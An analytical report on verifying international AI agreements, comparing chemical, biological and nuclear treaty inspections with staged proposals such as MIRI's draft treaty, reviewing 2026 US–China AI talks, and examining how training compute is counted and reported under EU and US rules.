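The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry with far more plants than the nuclear industry. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them. A fourth tier covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons.

| Tier | Example | When states must declare |
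|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Even small-scale production; a state may hold at most 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals, for permitted purposes such as research |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | Above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year at a plant, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | Above 30 tonnes a year at a plant |
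| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Generally above 200 tonnes a year at a site |

Inspections become less intensive further down the table. In the lowest two tiers, inspectors choose among the larger plants partly at random, and a cap limits the number of visits to each country. They check that the plant matches its declaration and, above all, that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. They do not try to account for the full quantity of chemicals such as phosgene. An AI agreement could also have tiers, with frequent visits to the largest clusters and occasional random visits to the rest.

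Any party to the Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site in that party's territory, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse, although it may protect secrets unrelated to the Convention. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. Only a three-quarters majority of the Convention's executive council can stop the inspection. No state has ever used this power, although on paper it is one of the strongest in arms control.

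*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) finds that states tend not to request an inspection of a suspected violator that has a great power as its patron. It proposes that unusual computing activity automatically trigger AI inspections, so that no government has to make an accusation. This might help, though the parties would still have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual. A yearly quota of short-notice visits, like the one in New START, would be a simpler remedy, because those visits were routine and implied no accusation.

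### Biological reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. These confidence-building measures are meant to reduce suspicion, and nobody verifies them.

In 2024, a record 113 states submitted a report, about 60% of the Convention's nearly 190 members. By mid-August 2025 another 102 reports had come in, 14 more than at the same point the year before, according to a briefing by the Convention's support unit in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Sixty-three states had reported in each of the past six years, and 35 had never reported, down from 62 in 2020.

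It is less clear that anyone uses the reports. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit asked some 60 national officials whether they read other states' reports. Only 7% did so regularly, and 59% hardly ever or never did. The head of the unit told delegates that the reports were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also point to doubts about completeness and accuracy, little analysis, and restricted access to many reports.

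In the 1980s, South Africa also developed biological weapons, in violation of the Convention. International inspectors verified that its nuclear programme had ended, but never did the same for its biological one. Members have been negotiating ways to strengthen the Convention, including on verification, but in August 2026 they still had much to do to meet a December deadline, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

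Voluntary AI reports could easily have the same problem. More submissions would be some progress, but somebody also has to read them and be able to ask questions about them.

### Adapting the IAEA's methods to AI

The IAEA now evaluates each state as a whole, as well as checking individual plants. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses for this and looks for an AI counterpart to each. The tools draw on states' reports, information the agency collects itself, and outside sources such as news, satellite images or other governments. Analysts compare these sources about once a year to reach a conclusion about the state.

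Krawec discusses three tools in detail. She rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The agency's own version collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts correct the automatic labels. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. She rates voluntary reporting as medium, since companies already publish documents about their models but could stop. She rates confidential hardware lists for each data centre as low, because they would require an international body with the power to demand them.

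These ratings describe how easily someone could start using each tool. Ranking the tools by how much they could establish would almost reverse the order. A public database will miss a data centre that nobody has written about. Voluntary reports have the same weaknesses as the biological ones. The hardware list is the hardest to obtain, but it would give inspectors specific claims to compare with their other information. Krawec's more general advice, to collect and compare several kinds of information, has stronger historical support.

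Some of the IAEA's practices would need little change to apply to AI. Owners could report a data centre when they begin building it, which would avoid the gap that Iraq used, and inspectors could have access to the whole site. Exporters could report chip sales, which would allow something like a material balance for chips. Environmental sampling has no obvious equivalent, because a finished calculation leaves no physical residue to sample. Material accounting also works for uranium because uranium-235 remains available to measure between inspections, whereas computing time does not.

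Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise two further difficulties. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI capabilities also change every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997. Their third contrast, that sarin has no civilian use while AI chips have many, seems overstated, because the Convention's lower tiers exist to cover phosgene and thousands of other products that have civilian uses.

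### When omissions came to light

Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme for years and uncovered it only after the country's military defeat gave them powers that no state would normally grant. They found the contradictions in North Korea's account within about a year of its declaration. South Africa revealed its past programme itself, 18 months after its agreement took effect, when inspectors were already asking about the right places.

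The difference between Iraq and North Korea is partly due to timing, because the agency had learned from Iraq to take samples and accept intelligence. But North Korea had also made a precise claim about a plant that inspectors could enter, and the hidden plutonium had passed through that plant. Iraq's larger secret plants used domestically produced uranium and were separate from the declared facilities, so the agency had few figures to check against each other. Unreported training on a declared cluster would be closer to the North Korean case if inspectors could find some trace of it, while a hidden data centre full of smuggled chips would be closer to the Iraqi one.

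## The stages that have been proposed for AI

Washington and Moscow worked out their data exchanges one treaty at a time, but researchers who study possible AI agreements have tried to plan the steps in advance. The longest plan is an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California.

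### MIRI's six stages

MIRI wants governments to stop work towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. Its proposed treaty would therefore require states to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours, while 16 H100s would take about five years.

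MIRI concedes that there is no political will for such a treaty. The appendix sketches a hypothetical way the United States and China might come to agree to it.

In stage one, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI development. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks or elections. Each government begins to track AI hardware and research, and makes "limited declarations" of what it has found. The appendix does not specify what these declarations contain, so they could give a national total of chips or something much vaguer. Research on verification methods starts at the same time.

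Most of the actual disclosure comes in stage two. Once a year, the United States and China give each other confidential reports on their "high-consequence" AI systems, which cover:

- the purpose and capabilities of each system
- the hardware it runs on
- the locations and capacities of data centres

These reports exclude model weights and algorithms. Each government also notifies the other before training runs and releases above agreed thresholds. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials from the two governments get a secure channel to one another. Other states can join voluntarily. They report how many data centres and large models they have above the thresholds, using standard forms that Washington and Beijing have already tried out.

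Declaring locations and capacities goes much further than declaring a national total, and under MIRI's route governments would do so without inspectors, a full stage before they tested any method of checking chip use. The INF Treaty introduced site lists and inspections together, so each side could visit the sites the other had declared. A satellite can confirm that a declared building exists and has a large power supply, but it cannot count the chips inside.

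A complete list of high-consequence systems would amount to a model count, but the appendix does not define "high-consequence". One government might list every model above a compute threshold while the other listed only those it considered dangerous, so one could honestly report 40 systems and the other 4.

Stage three replaces voluntary reports with negotiated limits. The two governments negotiate a treaty to ban large training runs, concentrate chips in monitored facilities, monitor chip factories and restrict research. Meanwhile, they test ways of checking chip use, so that they know whether the checks work before a limit depends on them. The treaty takes effect in stage four. Stages five and six, in which the world works out how to build superintelligence safely and then builds it, require no new declarations.

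### Who would see the data under the treaty

Once the treaty is in force, an international technical body collects declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. It must pass everything, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which run their own verification efforts. As great powers, they would probably insist on this. But it would let the two main rivals see all the detailed records, and a major reason for having an international body hold such records is that rivals need not see them. A third country that joined would in effect be sending the details of its data centres to both governments.

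A more serious weakness is that the treaty, as drafted, apparently lets the United States and China each veto inspections of suspicious sites on their own territory. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection, and each party may have to accept up to 20 a year. But the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, must approve every inspection by consensus. Once it does, the host has 24 hours to open the site. MIRI modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspections go ahead unless that treaty's council stops them.

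MIRI does not hold rigidly to its sequence. Its six-stage plan puts hotlines between American and Chinese officials in stage two, along with sharing the locations of large data centres, but a separate list of things governments could do immediately includes both.

### Starting with companies

*The Closing Window*, from August 2026, also comes from MIRI, so it is not independent support for exchanging data-centre locations with China. It adds a domestic step, which has to come early because any national total would depend on what companies report. Companies would have to tell their own government about their AI capabilities, safety incidents and chip stockpiles, and the law would protect employees who reported violations. Governments could go further with outside audits, staff interviews and resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants.

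*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the fullest account of how domestic reporting could grow. Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposes modest duties that each become stricter over time. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need permission. They would also start by reporting large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers. Later, independent auditors would receive continuous, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres are used, and regulators could carry out inspections.

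One way to produce these usage reports is to send cryptographic challenges, which are puzzles with a time limit, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing. For the cluster in the opening example, these reports would show whether the chips were idle during the 275 undeclared days.

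Belfield would then build an International AI Agency in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, evaluate the newest ones.
2. The institutes share data and test models together.
3. Governments agree common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency compares companies' publications with the rules and with independent findings, and tries out remote monitoring.
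5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

A parallel Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a registry of unique chip identifiers, then add records of each change of owner, random audits and security features on the chips. States would have a strong reason to join, because those without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips.

Belfield hoped to build on American reporting duties that came from a 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The plan's threat to withhold chips may also have less effect on China, the country whose participation matters most. The United States already withholds its best chips from China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own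 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent also thinks China is probably many years behind, so access to foreign chips may still have some value.

### Starting with monitors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala University, propose layers that work at the same time. The main one is a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would draw on power-grid data, semiconductor export records, patterns of cloud use and operating data that companies send voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when the network detected something odd or a state asked for a visit. A new organisation would run all this, dealing with industry much as the chemical weapons inspectorate does and collecting data much as the test-ban organisation does with its 337 monitoring facilities.

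This scheme does not require waiting for an honest declaration, but it is somewhat weaker than the comparison with test-ban monitoring suggests. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, whereas grid data and export records belong to the states and companies under suspicion. A government that wanted to hide a data centre could also falsify the electricity figures it supplied.

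The Uppsala group bases its design on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties among many states, international bodies supplied the inspectors almost half the time, and those bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten promises not to interfere with national technical means were in two-party treaties. MIRI's route starts with two countries and expands. If history is a guide, procedures that suit an exchange between the United States and China will need substantial changes when dozens of other states join.

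### The proposals side by side

The table groups the declarations from all these proposals by MIRI's stages. MIRI specifies no checks for its first two stages, so for those the table lists the means of checking that a suspicious recipient would have anyway.

| Stage | Content | Recipient | Available check | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage one | Companies' chip stockpiles, large data centres, AI capabilities and incidents | The company's own government | Legal power to demand documents; audits | Moderate, since the data stay in the country |
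| One | Limited data on tracked hardware, such as a national total of chips | The rival government, with some public statements | Sales estimates and intelligence | Low |
| Two | Locations and capacities of data centres | The rival government, in confidence | Satellite images and signs of power use | Moderate, since the sites are possible military targets |
| Two | Purpose, capabilities and hardware of high-consequence systems | The rival government, in confidence | Intelligence; tests of any system on public sale | High, since the reports show who is ahead |
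| Two | Advance notice of large training runs and releases | The rival government | Very little for training; releases become visible | High, since the notices show a company's plans |
| Two | Numbers of data centres and large models in other states | States that take part | Public databases and satellite images; little for models | Low |
| Three | Trial data on how chips are used, including usage reports | Auditors or joint test teams | Random challenges to chips; trial inspections | Moderate to high, depending on detail |
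| Four | Chip inventories, training runs that need approval, and monitoring data | The technical body, the United States and China | Inspectors with continuing access to chips; challenge inspections | Very high |

Stage two is odd because it combines the site list with reports on capabilities, even though the two differ greatly in how sensitive they are and how well anyone can check them. Large data centres are hard to conceal from satellites, so a government that declares them reveals little that its rival could not learn anyway. The capabilities of an unreleased model are among a company's most valuable secrets, and a rival could hardly confirm them from outside. Negotiators would do better to split the stage and exchange site lists first. Advance notices of training runs could follow, and reports on capabilities could wait until both sides had more reason to believe them.

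### Objections to going step by step

MIRI argues for stages only briefly, on the grounds that each one reinforces the next. Belfield cites the history of the IAEA, whose first safeguards guidelines, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. By 2024 the agency had 178 members and carried out intrusive inspections. The example is less encouraging given how long this took, since the Model Additional Protocol came some 40 years after the agency's founding.

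The stages for AI cannot take 40 years. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years. A threshold that negotiators agreed on in stage two might be badly out of date by stage four. If a company trained a dangerous model in the meantime, no later stage could provide assurance that every copy had been deleted.

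A false opening total has to agree with everything the state declares afterwards. This is the usual reply to another complaint, that the totals are worthless because nobody can check them. Suppose a state has 1.2 million H100-equivalents and declares 1 million. When it lists its sites, it must leave out enough of them to hide 200,000. Those chips would draw roughly 220 megawatts, going by the figures for OpenAI at the end of 2025 (1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents). A single data centre of that size would be large and conspicuous. The chips would be much easier to overlook if they were spread over 20 buildings at 11 megawatts each, but more people would have to keep the secret. If the state later agreed to a registry of chip identifiers, it would also have to explain every hidden chip that appeared in a seller's records. Only chips bought outside the normal market would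 escape this check.

Until the later stages begin, a false total can also do harm. The rival may accept a limit that the cheat has already exceeded if the total is too low, or hurry to catch up if it is too high. The sensible precaution is not to rely on the total, just as American officials did not rely on the SALT II table.

The reply about consistency only works if there are later stages, and governments may stop at the first one. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged reports since 1987 and still have no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, went from the INF Treaty to START I in four years. A state that lied in its opening total would have a particular reason to stop at the first stage. Its refusal to continue would look suspicious, but an honest state with chips in secret military data centres might refuse too.

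MIRI's appendix has no dates for moving between stages, although the treaty itself has a timetable for locating chips. Negotiators could reduce the risk of stalling by setting the date of the first site exchange in the same document as the first totals. Belfield's import rule would also reduce this risk, because a state that stopped co-operating would lose something. Even a stalled first step may be better than no exchange, as long as officials do not mistake it for verification.

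*The Closing Window* also describes a danger that seems underrated. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand to keep some hidden from monitors. A published sequence of stages would show them how long they had to do this, much as the CFE negotiations gave the Soviet Union time to move its tanks. The remedy is to start tracking chips before negotiations make progress. Governments can follow chip sales and photograph construction sites without a rival's permission, and MIRI's draft recommends using intelligence this way to establish a baseline before any treaty takes effect.

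These objections are better read as reasons to keep the early stages short and to avoid basing any limit on those stages. They do not make an immediate, fully verified treaty more likely.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May summit produced new channels for consultation, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes their promise as uncertain.

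Before the September summit, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency". According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the leaders then agreed on a China–US AI Dialogue about risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents.

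The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same two items but called the subject "super intelligence". Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He uses it for AI in general, whereas MIRI uses it for a future technology that it wants to prevent. Anyone drafting a declaration form would first have to define the term.

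In mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026). Bessent said they would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced AI.

At the same time, the United States was tightening its controls on chips. It signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains, including a promise to combat smuggling. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. These measures make even a stage-one declaration awkward for China, because an honest one would count smuggled chips and reveal rented capacity that American officials could then restrict.

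Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi also called for more communication on AI to prevent safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

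The most specific result came from Bessent, who said on American television the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. This would considerably extend the two countries' 2024 agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included the extension, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

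On MIRI's scale, the two governments have done some of the political work of stage one and agreed in principle to the communication channel of stage two. They have not announced any exchange of figures on chips, data centres or training runs, so the declarations in stage one have yet to begin.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) classes the September steps as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power, and they include no verification or enforcement. They could, however, lower the risk that an accident or a misunderstanding turns into a conflict. Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance on how such measures might fare.

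The classification is right but broad. Most of MIRI's first two stages would also be confidence-building measures, since voluntary reports don't limit anyone's chips. A hotline that nobody uses and an annual list of every large data centre would both fit the definition, although only the list would help verify a later limit. An incident channel falls somewhere between them. To give a useful warning, officials would have to say which system was involved and what it did, so they would get at least some practice in making specific statements that the other side could compare with its own evidence.

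Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. VOA reports that Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. For now, a direct exchange of figures with China is therefore more feasible than Belfield's agency or the Uppsala inspectorate.

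## Measuring and reporting training compute

Governments would get their figures on large training runs from developers. A developer can calculate its training compute from the model's design or from how long its chips spent training the model. The two results usually agree to within a factor of two. Larger disagreements arise over which work counts toward a model's total.

### Counting operations or chip-hours

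To count from the design, a developer needs to know how many weights the model uses at each step and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per weight. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple approximation:

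training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues included the extra operations that long texts need and got 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7% more.

The hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips by their achieved speed and running time, can include work that the design formula leaves out. For example, developers often save memory by having chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, they perform eight operations per weight and token instead of six. But a developer's chip-hours leave out work on machines it does not control, such as queries to another company's model.

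Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If a developer gets 8.5 × 10²⁵ from the design and 1.2 × 10²⁶ from the chips, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10²⁶, just over a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer that could choose its method would report the lower figure and stay below the threshold.

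The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. One of the Commission's worked examples shows how far a hardware estimate can go wrong. A model with one billion weights took 370,000 hours of H100 time, and the Commission arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at half their peak speed. By the design formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest training set that the Commission lists for any other model. Probably the chips ran well below half their peak speed, or some of the hours went to other work.

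Parties to an agreement would also have to define what counts as an operation. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers, and Erben and colleagues calculate that the 6 in the formula could then fall as low as 0.16. A run that would otherwise count as 10²⁶ FLOP would then count as 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

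### What belongs to a model

If a compute threshold brings legal duties, developers have a reason to count as little compute as possible. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles to make undercounting harder. Their starting point is that a developer should count all the compute used to develop a model, including work that leaves no direct trace in the final weights.

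The main example is DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for the model, but left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek also used to train V3. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher. However, adding the full cost of both models would count their shared training twice, because DeepSeek had built R1 on an early version of V3.

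The European Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher model but counts the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data. Casper and colleagues would also count the teacher's training, unless the developer got the teacher free from someone else. Neither rule works well when one teacher helps train a dozen models, because counting its training in full for each model overstates the total, while leaving it out understates the compute behind each one.

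A similar problem is whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is data produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the computing for all 100. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude the computing used for synthetic data, since the same data could train any number of models, although they acknowledge that the preamble to the EU's AI Act supports counting it.

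The Commission and Erben's group both exclude failed runs from training compute. The Commission's rule leaves out experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. This is reasonable for small trials, but it seems generous to a developer that trains five full-size models and releases the best. Casper and colleagues would count all five, because choosing among them is part of how the developer gets a good model.

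In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Measuring this compute needs particular care because generating the attempts can take far more computing than adjusting the weights. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game of Go, Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took 10¹¹. A rule that covered only changes to the weights would have missed 99.8% of this compute. Both they and the Commission would count the compute used to generate attempts, but the Commission excludes the training of separate models that do the scoring.

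Developers also keep working on a model after its main training run, often by fine-tuning it on a smaller, selected dataset. The Commission counts all later training by the same developer toward the model's total compute, so the total keeps growing even after release. If another company does the later training, the Commission normally treats that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

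Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only makes a model safer, so that the accounting does not discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training often makes models more capable as well. The Commission excludes safety tests but not safety training.

### One project, three totals

Suppose a developer wants a model with 300 billion active weights. Its first main training run goes badly and is abandoned after 15 trillion tokens, but a second succeeds and covers 30 trillion. Some of the data come from a teacher model with 500 billion active weights, which the developer had earlier trained on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the new model generates 15 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on 5 trillion of them.

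Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on a token takes about six. The table gives the results in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to 10.

| Work | Weight changes only | EU guidelines | Seven principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful main run | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning: training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
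| Private synthetic data | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Abandoned run | – | – | 2.7 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **6.3** | **8.2** | **16.9** |

The project's compute is 6.3 × 10²⁵ under the EU's method and 1.7 × 10²⁶ under the seven principles. An honest developer could therefore declare a figure below or above 10²⁶, depending on which method it had to use.

If the developer adds another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning a year later, the EU total rises to 1.02 × 10²⁶ and crosses the threshold as well. But if a different company does this extra training, it would not normally become responsible for a new model under the guidelines, because the training uses less than a third of the original compute.

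Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit itemised reports that auditors can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. This may be their most useful principle for an agreement between rival governments, because both could recalculate the total from the itemised figures whenever the definition changed. But the breakdown would reveal how a company divides its computing between methods, which competitors would like to know.

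### Reporting thresholds in law

Governments have already tried compute thresholds domestically. A US executive order of October 2023 introduced the first, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

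The order also required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. This requirement had a separate threshold, a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. Until the order was revoked in January 2025, the requirement gave the United States a legal basis for starting a national list of sites.

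In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million. A later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with the same compute threshold, and compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward it. Developers above the threshold must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each developer determines for itself whether the law applies. None has to declare its training compute, and no official routinely receives the figure.

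The EU comes closer to a real first-stage declaration. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, giving the estimate to two significant figures and describing their method. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they submit the notice to its AI Office through a confidential platform. The public and rival governments therefore do not see it.

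Erben and colleagues had recommended a fuller notice, with the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the expected share of peak speed and the basic design of the model. They also proposed sending it in three stages, when the developer allocates the computing, after training, and when the model is final. With these details, officials could have compared the two methods of counting. A single estimate with a description of the method gives them much less information.

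On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security and another, to more than 30 companies, about copyright and summaries of training data. It mentions no request about compute figures. The office could audit such figures, but there is no public sign that it has.

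The EU rules also cover only models that companies supply or use commercially in the Union. A company that keeps a model purely for its own research may never have to notify anyone. An agreement on dangerous training runs could not allow this exception.

The US Congress had not passed a federal equivalent by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by a Democrat and a Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

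The amount of compute that a dollar threshold allows depends on market prices. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50, then $100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. If the price halves, the same money buys twice as much. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the rules, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write data, which is expensive but takes no computing, or generate it by machine, which costs less but takes a lot of computing. SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, which makes avoidance easier. The revenue test in the Kill Switch Act would exclude even a very expensive model if the developer had not yet offered it to anyone.

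The original version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revised version that would let state laws stand if they are more protective.

### Why the number loses meaning

As methods become more efficient, any threshold fixed in FLOP goes out of date, but at a very uncertain rate. *The Closing Window* cites yearly gains of 3- to 60-fold, which imply that after two years a developer could match an earlier model with between 1/9 and 1/3,600 of its compute. That range is too wide to base an automatic adjustment on.

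Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold each year from 2018 to 2024. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the EU threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation, and France and Germany pressed it to do so in 2025.

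Regulators who want to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models need to raise the threshold as training runs grow, and Erben's group recommends 10²⁶ for the EU. But if a treaty is meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, the parties need to lower the threshold as methods improve. Negotiators would have to decide which goal to pursue before choosing a number.

Training after the main run can also improve a model greatly with little compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as the original training. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on later training, and the model's reasoning improved by much more than that share would suggest.

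Models can also gain ability from computing used while they answer, which the training total does not include. The model in the worked example needs about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 200 times as much. Two countries could declare identical training runs but have very different capabilities if one had many more chips to run its model, so declarations of training compute are more informative alongside declarations of chips. *The Closing Window* points out that if dangerous abilities require a great deal of computing while the model answers, they may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

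### Runs split between sites or companies

Splitting a training run between data centres does not change the number of operations, so an honest developer will declare nearly the same total. But it can let a developer avoid a threshold that applies to each site. Three data centres with 40,000 H100s each would all have been below the American cluster threshold, even at the chips' faster 8-bit speed. Together, at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days, plus any time lost to communication between sites.

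*The Closing Window* lists several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could look for suspicious transfers between sites, though a competent adversary might disguise them. Each option has a drawback. Lowering the size threshold, for example, would subject many more small sites to monitoring.

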